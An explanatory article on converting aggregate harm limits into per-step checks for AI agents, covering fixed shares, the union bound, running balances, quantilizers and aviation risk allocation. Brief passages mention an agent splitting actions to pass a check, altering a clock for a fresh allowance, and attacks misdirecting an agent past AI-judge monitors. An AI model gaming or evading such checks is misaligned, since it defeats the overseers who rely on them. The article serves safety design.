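# Converting aggregate harm limits into decisions an agent can check one step at a time

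## Aggregate limits and one-step checks: the basic terms

An aggregate limit is a cap on a total across many actions, a period of time or many agents. Examples include a monthly budget and the maximum radiation dose a worker may absorb in a year. An agent under such a limit still acts one step at a time, so it needs a way to decide on each step. A one-step check tests a single proposed action before the agent takes it and returns either "allow" or "refuse". The difficulty is designing a check whose answers together keep the total within the limit.

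An AI assistant that makes payments for its user might have two limits. It may spend at most 1,000 dollars a day, and its chance of making any serious mistake over 200 actions, such as paying a fraudster or sending a large sum to the wrong account, must stay under 1 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that already lets AI agents complete purchases, with the user's approval and a security check every time. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), the company expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Nobody would then review each purchase, so protecting the user would depend on a limit on the total.

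### Why a single action does not settle the matter

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay 300 dollars when the daily limit is 1,000 dollars. The payment stays within the limit only if earlier payments that day total 700 dollars or less, so a check that looks only at this payment can't determine whether it breaks the limit.

Anyone can check the dollar limit in the evening by adding up the day's payments, but the limit on mistakes is harder to check. An action with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious mistake looks safe, but if mistakes are independent, 200 such actions carry an 18 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). To keep the total under 1 percent, each action could carry a chance of only about 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. Counting mistakes afterwards helps little, because an assistant with the 18 percent risk still completes about four in five runs without a mistake, and those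 runs look the same as clean runs by an assistant that keeps the limit.

The same gap exists for rules that involve no arithmetic. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a sequence of individually permitted actions can violate a global policy.

### The four parts of an aggregate limit

The limit "a thousand dollars a day" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what counts towards the total, which time window applies, whose actions are included, or in what sense the limit must hold.

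American air-quality law shows how much detail a finished limit needs. The Environmental Protection Network (2019) lists four components of an air-quality standard: the indicator (what an instrument measures), the averaging time, the form (the statistic that decides compliance) and the level. The first three correspond to what counts, the window and the sense, and the level is the number. The list omits "whose actions", presumably because an outdoor air standard covers all sources together.

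**What counts.** The assistant's total could include every amount it pays or every amount it authorises, and refunds might or might not reduce it. Circle, which supplies digital wallets for AI agents, counts the full amount of a permission for someone else to draw tokens as soon as the agent submits it. An action's cost is the amount of the limited quantity it uses up, whether money, dose or risk.

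The **window** is the period over which the total accumulates before it resets or rolls forward. If a daily limit of 1,000 dollars resets at midnight, the assistant can spend 1,000 dollars at 11:50 p.m. and another 1,000 at 12:10 a.m. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. One window is often not enough. Circle, for example, requires customers who set custom limits to state separate caps per transaction, day, week and month.

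**Whose actions.** *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the running example of an email and payments assistant that must not send any one recipient more than a set sum in a day. If that sum were 1,000 dollars, the assistant could send 1,000 dollars to each of ten recipients, 10,000 dollars in total, without breaking the rule. Two assistants with separate limits could likewise spend twice what their shared user intended. Sometimes nobody can add up the total. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over a shirt that an agent bought against instructions. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each hold accurate records, but each can verify only the part it sees.

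**The sense in which the limit must hold** is the part most easily left unstated, and it changes the limit's meaning the most. In EPA's *NAAQS Table*, which lists the national air quality standards, the three-month average for lead may never exceed its level, while carbon monoxide may exceed its level no more than once a year. Nitrogen dioxide has two standards, and a city could meet either one while failing the other. The first is an annual mean of 53 parts per billion. The second is 100 parts per billion for the 98th percentile of each day's highest hourly concentration, averaged over three years.

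### Hard caps, averages, chances and rates

Four senses recur across the fields that use aggregate limits.

| Kind of limit | What it requires | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The total does not exceed the limit in any single run | The assistant never spends more than 1,000 dollars in a day |
| Expected-cost limit | The average total, over all the ways events might turn out, stays within the limit | Spending averages at most 1,000 dollars a day |
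| Chance limit | The probability that a bad event happens at all, or that the total exceeds a stated amount, stays within the limit | The chance of any serious mistake in 200 actions stays under 1 percent |
| Error-rate limit | The ratio of bad actions to all actions stays within the limit | At most 1 percent of the assistant's actions are serious mistakes |

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) contains a construction that shows how much the first two differ. In a version translated into payments, a supplier bills the assistant 1,000 dollars on half of all days, at random. Later each day, the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to make an optional 1,000-dollar purchase, without checking whether the supplier has billed it.

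- Average spending is ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1,000 = 1,000 dollars a day, which meets the expected-cost limit.
- On ½ × ½ = ¼ of days both payments occur and the total is 2,000 dollars, which breaks the hard cap.

The overshoot can be arbitrarily large. If the supplier bills on only one day in a hundred, but for 50,000 dollars, the average is still 1,000 dollars a day, yet the assistant spends 51,000 on one day in 200. Lowering the limit on the average doesn't fix the original case either. McMahan and Zhu show that the limit would have to fall to 500 dollars, all of which would go to the supplier's bills, so the assistant could never make the optional purchase. An assistant that checked for a bill first would buy only on days without one. In the original case that is half of all days, so it would make as many purchases as the coin-tossing assistant and never spend more than 1,000 dollars in a day.

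Xiong, Du and Huang also observe, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, that the expected total cost of a run can be small even if one step has a dangerous cost, because lower costs at other steps can offset it. A limit on the expected total is therefore wrong for a robot that must not hit anything, though it may be right for a user who cares only about the bill at the end of the year.

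A chance limit has a different weakness because it ignores the size of a breach. Suppose daily spending may exceed 1,000 dollars with a probability of at most 1 percent. An assistant that spends 1,000 dollars on 99 days out of 100 and a million on the remaining day keeps this rule, though it spends almost 11,000 dollars a day on average. McMahan and Zhu add that such a limit gives no reason for restraint once the budget is gone, because further spending does not make a breach more likely. Chance limits therefore work better for events whose occurrence is itself the harm, such as the serious mistake in the example, than for amounts.

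Unlike the other limits, the error-rate limit applies to a ratio. An assistant that makes exactly two serious mistakes in every 200 actions meets an error-rate limit of 1 percent. But its chance of making at least one serious mistake in those 200 actions is 100 percent, so it fails the chance limit. More activity can also bring a ratio back within its limit. Three mistakes in 200 actions are too many, but if the next 100 actions contain none, the rate falls to 1 percent. Total spending, by contrast, does not fall when the assistant makes more payments.

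For a hard cap, McMahan and Zhu require the total to stay within the budget at every moment, whereas Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit only the total at the end. The two requirements are equivalent if costs are never negative, but they can differ when refunds are possible. If an assistant with a 1,000-dollar budget has spent 1,400 dollars by noon and gets 400 back in the afternoon, it meets the limit at the end of the day but not at noon. Which requirement is right depends on what the limit protects. A limit on a car's fuel use, for example, has to hold throughout the trip, because a car that runs out of fuel can't reach the next filling station.

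### The two virtues of a check

A good check is sound and transparent, as Ray defines those terms. It is sound if the actions it lets through never break the limit, whatever sequence of actions the agent proposes. It is transparent if it lets every action through unaltered whenever the proposed sequence would have kept within the limit.

A check can be sound simply by refusing every action, or transparent simply by allowing them all. The first case matters in practice because, as Ray notes, a statistical procedure for certifying a check can end in the rule "refuse everything". A guarantee of soundness therefore means little unless we also know how much the check refuses. Ray measures this by utility loss, the probability that the check blocks or alters a compliant action.

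A simple check for the daily cap is both sound and transparent. It records what the assistant has spent today and allows a new payment if that amount plus the payment is at most 1,000 dollars. A stricter check with a limit of 800 dollars is still sound but not transparent, because it blocks payments that would bring the day's total to 900 dollars, which the cap allows.

Transparency guarantees less than it may appear to. If the assistant buys concert tickets for 900 dollars in the morning, the simple check refuses a 300-dollar electricity bill in the afternoon. The check works correctly by both of Ray's definitions. It compares payments only with the limit, not with each other.

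Ray proves that a check which decides before each irreversible action can be both sound and transparent only for rules where every breach occurs at a definite step, nothing can undo it afterwards, and the check can recognise that step in advance. A cap on transfers meets these conditions, but the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the assistant cannot take back a payment that stays unconfirmed, and refusing a payment may block one that would have been confirmed.

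Expected-cost limits and chance limits also fall outside the class, because they apply to an average or a probability over many possible runs, so no single run can break them. A check for such a limit has to use estimates of what could happen.

In the payments example, one limit is therefore harder to check than the other. The check can read the amount of a payment, but whether the payment is a serious mistake is a matter of judgement, and the judge, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong. Ray applies a classical statistical result to show that, for each tolerated rate of missed violations, no rule using the same information can get below a certain rate of wrongful refusals. Lowering both rates at once from there requires better information.

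### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent under an expected-cost limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It builds on the ordinary Markov decision process, in which an agent observes the current state of its surroundings, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A rule for choosing actions is a policy. The constrained version gives each action a cost as well and admits only policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit. Leaving out the discount factors that Wachi and colleagues include for later rewards and costs, the problem is

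$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le B .$$

Here π is the policy, *s* and *a* are the state and action at step *t*, *H* is the number of steps, *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost and *B* is the limit. 𝔼 is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows π.

For the assistant, the state includes the bills it knows about and the time of day, the reward is its usefulness to the user, and the cost is the money it pays. The limit on mistakes can also be expressed this way, at least approximately. If a serious mistake has a cost of 1, every other action has a cost of 0, and *B* is just below 0.01, then the expected number of serious mistakes stays under 0.01. The chance of making any serious mistake also stays under 0.01, because by the union bound it is at most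 the expected number.

The formula applies the limit once, from the starting point. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) object that this does not match how people judge systems in use. Suppose half of all days are quiet and cost 200 dollars, and the other half are busy and cost 1,800. The expected cost at the start of the day is 1,000 dollars, so the policy satisfies a limit of 1,000. By mid-morning on a busy day, the user can expect to spend 1,800, but the policy still satisfies the limit because the formula applies it only at the start. Gan and Mandal propose a stricter model, in which the expected remaining cost must satisfy a bound after every history the agent might reach.

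More importantly for one-step checks, an expected-cost limit always has a best policy that looks only at the current state and chooses partly at random, as McMahan and Zhu recall. This policy ignores past costs unless the state includes them. The coin-tossing assistant was such a policy. Under a hard cap, ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily bad, and the usual remedy is to add the total cost so far to the state (state augmentation). However, Wachi and colleagues note that a hard cap, being stricter, usually lowers the reward an agent can obtain.

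### Three ways to convert a limit into a check

The model's condition applies to a whole policy, so it can't be used on its own to check a single step, such as the 300-dollar payment the assistant just proposed. Three conversions can produce a test for that step.

- A **fixed share** is a part of the aggregate limit that someone assigns in advance to a step, source or agent, and an action passes if its cost fits within its share.
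- A **running balance** is the aggregate limit minus what earlier actions have used, and an action passes if the balance covers its cost.
- A **price on harm** is a fixed charge per unit of cost, known in the mathematics of constrained problems as a Lagrange multiplier, and an action passes if its benefit exceeds the charge.

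## Dividing the limit into fixed shares

With fixed shares, each check compares one action with one number and requires no record of earlier actions, so two assistants that never communicate can each keep to half of a limit. Radiation regulators use the same idea when they assign each source of exposure a part of a person's permitted dose.

Fixed shares can block actions that the total limit would allow. If a designer divides a daily limit of 1,000 dollars equally among ten expected payments, each payment can be at most 100 dollars. The agent then can't pay a 300-dollar electricity bill, even on a day with no other payments. A running total avoids this and is easy to keep for money, so fixed shares have little to offer there. They are more useful for risk, where nobody can see afterwards how much of the limit an action used.

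### The union bound

Designers divide a chance limit using the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

To see why, imagine a million runs of 200 actions each. Count the runs that contain at least one serious mistake, then count all the serious mistakes. The number of mistakes can't be smaller than the number of runs with a mistake, because each of those runs contains at least one. Dividing both counts by a million gives

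$$\Pr(\text{at least one mistake}) \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_{200},$$

where $p_t$ is the chance of a serious mistake at action *t*. If every $p_t$ is at most 1 percent ÷ 200 = 0.005 percent, the chance of any mistake is at most 1 percent.

The shares need not be equal. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) prove, for a planner that steers aircraft and spacecraft, that any nonnegative shares work if their sum is at most the limit. The mistakes also need not be independent. One mistake may make the next more likely, as long as the check still keeps the next action within its share.

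### How much of the limit goes unused

The union bound holds however the mistakes are related, but the relation determines how much of the allowed risk the agent can use.

| How mistakes are related | True chance of any mistake at 0.005 percent per action | Largest equal share that keeps the 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever occur in the same run | 1 percent | 0.005 percent |
| Independent | 0.995 percent | 0.005025 percent |
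| All occur together or not at all | 0.005 percent | 1 percent |

The chance of error that each payment can be allowed barely changes if mistakes are independent, but it can be much larger if they coincide. Suppose the only thing that can go wrong is that the assistant misreads its instructions at the start and then gets all 200 payments wrong. Each payment could carry the full 1 percent chance, because the same misreading causes every error. A designer who allows each payment only 0.005 percent leaves 199/200 of the limit unused.

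That waste is hard to recover safely. A designer who allows a 1 percent chance of a mistake per action, assuming that mistakes happen together, faces an 87 percent chance of at least one mistake if they are independent. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical planning problems are closer to the case with no waste, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another. An AI assistant may well be different, because one misunderstanding can cause mistakes in many payments.

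Small shares are also hard to verify. Ray considers an AI judge that scores proposed actions, and uses example violations to set a blocking threshold so that the judge misses no more than a fixed fraction of violations. For a 1 percent limit divided over 200 actions, that fraction is 0.005 percent. The calibration method allows for the next violation being a miss, so with *n* examples it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) unless it blocks everything. Certifying 0.005 percent would take 19,999 examples. Ray tested 23 judges with 35 examples, using half at a time for calibration, and at a target of 5 percent per action the method blocked everything for every judge. With at most 18 calibration examples, the lowest miss rate it could certify without blocking everything was 1/(18 + 1), or about 5.3 percent.

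Ray's alternative is to calibrate on complete episodes, which removes the division by 200. About 99 recorded episodes could then be enough for the 1 percent limit. But the recordings have to resemble the episodes where the check will be used, and an agent may behave differently once the check starts refusing its actions.

### When the number of actions is wrong or unknown

The share of 0.005 percent per action keeps the total risk within the limit only for up to 200 actions. If the assistant takes 400, the bound rises to 400 × 0.005 = 2 percent, and the true chance of harm is 1.98 percent if the risks are independent. Each extra action still passes the check, so the designer needs a second rule that stops the assistant after 200 actions.

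Resetting the limit for each batch of 200 doesn't solve the problem, because the limit then applies to each batch instead of the whole. If batches are independent and each has a 1 percent chance of a mistake, at least one mistake is more likely than not after 69 batches.

If nobody knows how many actions there will be, the shares can shrink so that even an endless series has a finite sum. A common choice uses Euler's result that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6. Action *t* gets the share

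$$\delta_t = \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2}\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the whole limit. The shares add up to exactly Δ if the series never ends, and to less if it stops. Statisticians ration false alarms over open-ended series of tests in a similar way.

With a limit of 1 percent, the first action may carry a 0.61 percent chance of harm and the tenth only 0.0061 percent. The first ten actions together receive 94 percent of the limit. From the twelfth action on, each share is smaller than the equal share of 0.005 percent, and by the 200th it is only one in 6.6 million, so in practice the assistant would soon have to refuse everything.

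Other series shrink more slowly, but their later shares still become very small. If shares never increase, the share of action *t* can't exceed Δ/*t*, because every earlier share is at least as large and the shares can't add up to more than Δ. The 200th action therefore can't get more than 0.005 percent, which is the share it would have had if the designer had known there would be 200 actions and divided the limit equally.

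### Unequal shares set by need

Suppose 190 of the assistant's 200 payments are routine bills to known payees and ten go to new ones. If each routine bill needs only 0.0005 percent, the routine bills use 0.095 percent in total. That leaves about 0.09 percent for each payment to a new payee, 18 times the equal share. The guarantee is the same, but the check can now allow payments that it would refuse with equal shares.

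Ono and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a racing car that must finish with less than a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall. The driver keeps a safety margin from the wall, and a smaller share of the risk requires a wider margin. A narrow margin saves time at the corner by shortening the route but saves none on the straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corner.

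As an invented example, suppose the car passes ten points, nine on the straight and one at the corner, and its position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Equal shares of 0.01 percent require a margin of 37 centimetres at every point. If the corner gets 0.091 percent and the other points get 0.001 percent each, the corner margin falls to 31 centimetres and the others rise to 43. Cutting a share to a tenth adds only about 6 centimetres because, under a normal distribution, the probability of a large error falls quickly with its size.

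Ono and Williams proposed a method for finding such shares in 2008, called iterative risk allocation:

1. Start with equal shares and compute the best path.
2. Find the points where the path touches the edge of its safety margin.
3. Take some of the unused risk from the other points and divide it among those where the path touches.
4. Compute the best path again, and repeat until it stops improving.

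No round can make the path worse, since the previous path still satisfies the new margins. The method is practical because the best path is easy to find once the shares are fixed. In *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023), for instance, each round is an ordinary quadratic optimisation.

Adapting the shares to each step can make much fuller use of the limit. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with iterative risk allocation on a vehicle-steering problem with a 3 percent limit. Equal shares left the true chance of failure far below 3 percent, while iterative risk allocation brought it very close. Equal shares wasted part of the limit because many steps had no use for their share, which is a separate problem from coinciding mistakes. A study of power-grid planning, *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance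 Constraints in OPF* (2020), also found that adapting the shares reduced excess caution, and that this helped more than the repeated solving that accompanied it.

Dividing the limit in advance requires a forecast of which steps will require taking risks. A racing driver can make that forecast because he knows where the corners are, but an assistant often doesn't know in the morning how many new payees it will have to pay that day.

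### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aviation has probably the best-known fixed share. A catastrophic failure condition is a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more faults, that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft. Regulators expect each such condition to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The history in FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, begins with British work on Concorde in the 1960s:

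- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- About a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷.
- Regulators assumed a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, so each gets 10⁻⁹.

The Concorde standard used only the first two steps and applied 10⁻⁷ to all catastrophic conditions together. British regulators added the division by a hundred because analysing every hazard together was impractical. The European guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* gives the same reason: nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the overall target until engineers have analysed all its systems collectively. A fixed share gives each engineering team a test for its own system.

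The accident rate recorded past performance, not a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. It was also a rate per hour, so the expected number of accidents grows with the fleet. In the mailing-list discussion *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ladkin (2024) quotes a calculation Lloyd and Tye published in 1982. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year at a total risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, would have one catastrophic system failure in about 30 years. Lloyd and Tye considered that close to "virtually never". But Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service, and a fleet of that size would have one every three years if each aircraft flew the same hours at the same risk per hour.

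Over 30 years, such a fleet would fly about 100 million hours. In that time, a single failure condition at its limit would be expected to occur 0.1 times, which fits the official description of "extremely improbable" as something not anticipated in the life of all aircraft of a type. A hundred such conditions would be expected to produce ten failures in total, so shares that look negligible individually can add up to a significant number.

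**The tenth assigned to systems** was a rough estimate, and it leaves out causes that engineers can't quantify. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew or maintenance errors. The JAA, in its older European guidance *System Design and Analysis*, likewise judged it infeasible to assess how many software errors remain after testing. Regulators instead control software through requirements on how companies develop it, so software errors are not included in the sum.

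EASA says the hundred failure conditions were "assumed, arbitrarily". An aircraft with 300 conditions, each at the 10⁻⁹ limit, would have a total risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The FAA also accepts calculated values up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so 300 conditions could total as much as 9 × 10⁻⁷, almost the whole historical accident rate from all causes. Many conditions presumably fall well below their limit, so the actual total should be lower. Still, Koopman, in *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024), calls 10⁻⁹ a legacy number and suggests that it might be 10 to 100 times too permissive, since modern fleets are larger and aircraft contain more equipment that can fail catastrophically.

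According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, European regulators also plan to apply the number to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, although the assumption of a hundred conditions was made for large aeroplanes.

The hundred shares can be added without assuming **independence**, because the union bound holds however the failures are related. Independence matters within each share, where engineers often reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying the probabilities of two separate failures. If two backup channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a fire that destroys both channels, the probability that both fail is at least 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore asks for specific studies of fires, lightning, maintenance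 errors and other common causes.

Regulators combine the number with other rules. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under the numbers and these other rules have had an acceptable safety record. That record is good evidence for the combination but provides little evidence about whether the division by a hundred was correct.

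### Quantilizers: a bound that multiplies

The shares so far require someone to estimate the risk of each action. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits harm without knowing which actions are harmful. It needs a trusted baseline, such as the choices a careful human would make, and a score for how useful each option looks. It takes the best-scoring options that together make up a fraction *q* of the baseline's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to the baseline. (*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, including how to treat ties at the threshold.)

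The random choice protects against errors in the score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a robot that receives falsely high rewards in some situations. An ordinary optimiser seeks out those situations. A quantilizing robot finds many ways to get a high reward and picks one at random, so it probably avoids the false rewards if they are rare.

No option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the baseline. With *q* = 0.1, an option that the human would choose 2 percent of the time gets at most 20 percent. It follows that for any cost *c* that is never negative,

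$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[c].$$

One choice at *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the human's expected cost.

Over several choices, these factors can multiply. Suppose a human manager postpones an insurance premium in one month out of ten, at random, and the policy lapses only after ten postponements in a row. The probability that the human lets it lapse over ten months is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. An assistant scores each month's options by how much money they save that month. Postponing always scores best and makes up exactly the top tenth of the human's choices, so the assistant postpones every month and the policy is certain to lapse. The assistant is ten times as likely as the human to postpone in any one month, which makes it ten billion times as likely to postpone ten months in a row.

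This is the worst case. If the harm from each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, ten choices cause at most ten times the human's total expected harm. The explosion occurs when harm depends on a combination of steps, which a bound on each step can't detect.

The remedy is to apply the bound to the whole policy, which is the assistant's complete rule for all ten months. The assistant ranks policies by their total score and draws one from the top tenth of those the human might follow. Any policy, and therefore any sequence of actions, is then at most ten times as likely as it would be if the human were acting. The chance of a lapse is at most one in a billion.

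A designer could get the same guarantee step by step, but would have to divide the factor of ten among the steps. With ten steps, each would need *q* = 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.79, so the assistant could discard only the worst fifth of the human's options at each step. With 200 steps, it could discard only about the worst 1 percent and would act almost like the human. Drawing whole policies allows much stronger selection, though the guarantee also limits what the agent can achieve. If the human would reach a goal once in a million attempts, the quantilizer reaches it at most once in 100,000.

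### What counts as one step

The insurance example has a bound of ten if the ten months count as one choice and ten billion if they count as ten choices. The choice of step matters less for the union bound, as long as the designer recalculates the shares when the steps change. For example, 200 payments at 0.005 percent and 40 batches of five at 0.025 percent both add up to 1 percent. But if the share stays at 0.005 percent and the assistant's software begins to count each batch as one action, the limit becomes five times stricter. If the software instead counts every click as an action with that share, the limit loosens, and an agent might split an action on purpose to pass the check.

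An agent doesn't need to set aside a share of the limit for options it considers but doesn't take. Ono and colleagues let the racing car choose between two routes, each planned with the full 0.1 percent risk, because the car will drive only one of them.

Aviation has to choose two units for dividing the limit. The first is the failure condition, which regulators define by its effect on the aircraft. In the FAA's worked example, all the combinations of faults that lead to one effect share a single allowance of 10⁻⁹. An engineer who listed each combination as a separate condition would give the same catastrophe several allowances.

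The second unit is the flight hour. EASA normally calculates the average probability per flight hour by dividing the probability of failure during a typical flight by the length of that flight. For example, if a landing-gear fault can cause a catastrophe only at touchdown and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing, its average on ten-hour flights is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit. On one-hour flights the average rises to 10⁻⁸ per hour and exceeds the limit, even though passengers face the same chance of gear failure on landing.

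## Deducting each action from what is left

Fixed shares waste part of a limit because one step can't use what another step leaves over. A running balance avoids this by deducting the cost of each allowed action from a single account:

$$\text{allow if } c_t \le b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t, \qquad b_1 = B .$$

Here $b_t$ is the balance before step *t*, $c_t$ is the cost of the proposed action and *B* is the whole limit. With a limit of 1,000 dollars a day, an assistant that has paid a 300-dollar electricity bill has 700 dollars left for the rest of the day. The balance can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed the limit. Nobody has to forecast how many actions there will be. Software that handles several payments at once also needs to reserve money for each one, so that two payments can't both use the same 700 dollars.

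### The balance as part of the agent's state

An agent can't plan well under a hard cap unless it knows how much of the cap is left. In the earlier example, a supplier bills the assistant 1,000 dollars on half of all days. Under a memoryless policy, which ignores past costs, the assistant could never make its optional 1,000-dollar purchase, because if it had any chance of buying, it would break the cap on some days. McMahan and Zhu point out that there is no limit to how valuable the forgone purchase could be.

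State augmentation solves this by adding the balance to the agent's state. The agent doesn't have to remember individual payments, because 600 dollars spent in one payment leaves the same balance as 600 dollars spent in twenty. Once the state includes the balance and the agent chooses only among actions the balance covers, ordinary planning methods can find the best policy under the cap. That policy never needs to choose at random, whereas the best policy under a limit on expected cost may need to.

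Some actions have a cost that isn't known until afterwards. If a taxi ride could cost between 20 and 60 dollars, McMahan and Zhu's check allows it only when the balance is at least 60 dollars. After the ride, the check deducts the actual fare.

Deciding how best to use the balance can be hard, even though checking a payment against it is easy. Suppose the assistant first gets an offer for 600 dollars with a benefit of 7, then two offers for 500 dollars, each with a benefit of 5. If it accepts the first, the remaining balance covers neither of the others, and the assistant ends the day with a benefit of 7 instead of 10. Choosing the best set of purchases within a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

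The difficulty depends on how many different totals the agent could reach. Whole-dollar payments under a 1,000-dollar cap can produce only 1,001 totals, which a computer handles easily. With arbitrary fractional costs, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. When they rounded the costs, 100 steps took about two seconds.

Rounding errors add up. If software rounds each of 200 payments down to the nearest ten cents, it can undercount spending by up to 20 dollars. An internal limit of 980 dollars leaves a buffer for this error, so true spending stays within 1,000 dollars. However, if the only useful purchase costs exactly 1,000 dollars, even this small buffer eliminates the entire benefit.

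### Which rules a check with memory can enforce

A check made before each irreversible action can be sound and transparent only if every breach of the rule happens at a definite, irreparable step that the check can detect in advance. By Ray's theorem, these conditions are also sufficient. The check tracks the agent's state under the rule and blocks exactly those actions that would break it, as the balance check does for a cap.

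A check that must answer "allow" or "refuse" at once can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could always still arrive, so no step definitely breaks the rule. Ray notes that a more powerful mechanism could enforce it by holding each payment back until the confirmation arrives, but an immediate check can't do that. A designer could instead use the rule "no new payment until the last one is confirmed", which the check can enforce because a violation would occur at a definite payment.

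A check can detect a breach in advance only if it stores enough information about past actions. A cap on daily transfers to each recipient, for example, needs a separate running total for every recipient and day, so a check that stores only the last few payments can't enforce it. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't change, since a false date would give the agent a fresh allowance.

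Refunds make such rules harder to analyse. Before using a set of rules, a designer may want to know whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules that uses two totals that can each rise and fall. For a broad class of rules in which totals only rise, a program can always answer it. A check can still apply a rule with refunds, but automatic tools may be unable to find mistakes in it beforehand.

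The theorem assumes that refusing an action has no effect on the outside world. A cap remains safe if the agent only reacts to a refusal by proposing something else, because the check tests the new proposal too. But the reaction can affect other harms. Ray ran an AI agent on 389 tasks in which attackers tried to misdirect it, both without a check and with AI judges that could block its actions. With one of the judges, 29 attacks succeeded only without the check, and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking changes what the agent does next.

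### Spending freely or at an even pace

The balance check lets early actions use up the whole limit. To prevent this, a designer can divide the balance by the number of steps left, including the current one, and allow no action to use more than the result. This pacing check works like equal fixed shares, except that it spreads any unused amount over the remaining steps.

Suppose the limit is 10 units of harm over 10 steps, and at the first step the agent proposes an action that would cause 3 units. The balance check allows it because 3 is less than 10, but the pacing check blocks it because the allowance for that step is only 10/10 = 1. If the agent causes no harm in the meantime, the pacing check first allows the action at the eighth step, when the allowance rises from 10/4 = 2.5 to 10/3 ≈ 3.3.

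Both checks are sound, but only the balance check is transparent, because the pacing check would refuse the action at the first step even if the agent spent nothing afterwards. This caution is useful if the agent tends to waste money early, but harmful if it has large, irregular expenses, such as an electricity bill. Unlike the balance check, the pacing check also requires a known number of steps.

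Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies pacing to simulated driving. The system, called the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, checks each manoeuvre that a trained driving policy proposes:

1. It divides the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left.
2. It lowers the result if traffic is dense or changing quickly.
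3. It lets the manoeuvre through if its cost is at most that amount, and otherwise substitutes a safer one.

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on merging, motorway driving, an intersection and a racetrack, with four levels of variation in traffic. The average collision rate fell about 92 percent, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The smallest reduction was 84 percent, at the intersection. The baseline was the same driving policy without a shield, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the budget and how much would have come from any rule that replaces risky manoeuvres.

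The budget also measures how close the car comes to other vehicles rather than counting collisions, which are too rare in short simulations to guide the shield. Staying within the budget makes collisions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

As long as every action stays within its allowance, the budget part of the threshold never falls. If an action uses its full allowance of 1 from a balance of 10 with ten steps left, the next allowance is 9/9 = 1. If it uses less, the next allowance is larger. Only the adjustment for traffic can then make the shield stricter, which seems to conflict with Tomashevskiy's description of the shield as becoming stricter as the budget runs down.

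The theorem that connects the shield to the total limit has a related problem, because it requires the allowances to add up to no more than the budget. If the agent spends nothing until the last of ten steps, the allowances are 10/10, 10/9, 10/8 and so on up to 10/1, which add up to about 29, more than the budget of 10. The limit still holds because no allowance is ever larger than the balance.

That argument still depends on Tomashevskiy's explicit assumption that in every situation, some available action uses no more than the current allowance. A car with vehicles close on all sides may have no such manoeuvre. The shield in the experiments falls back on the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted proximity risk, but even that risk may be too high in such a situation.

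### Dead ends

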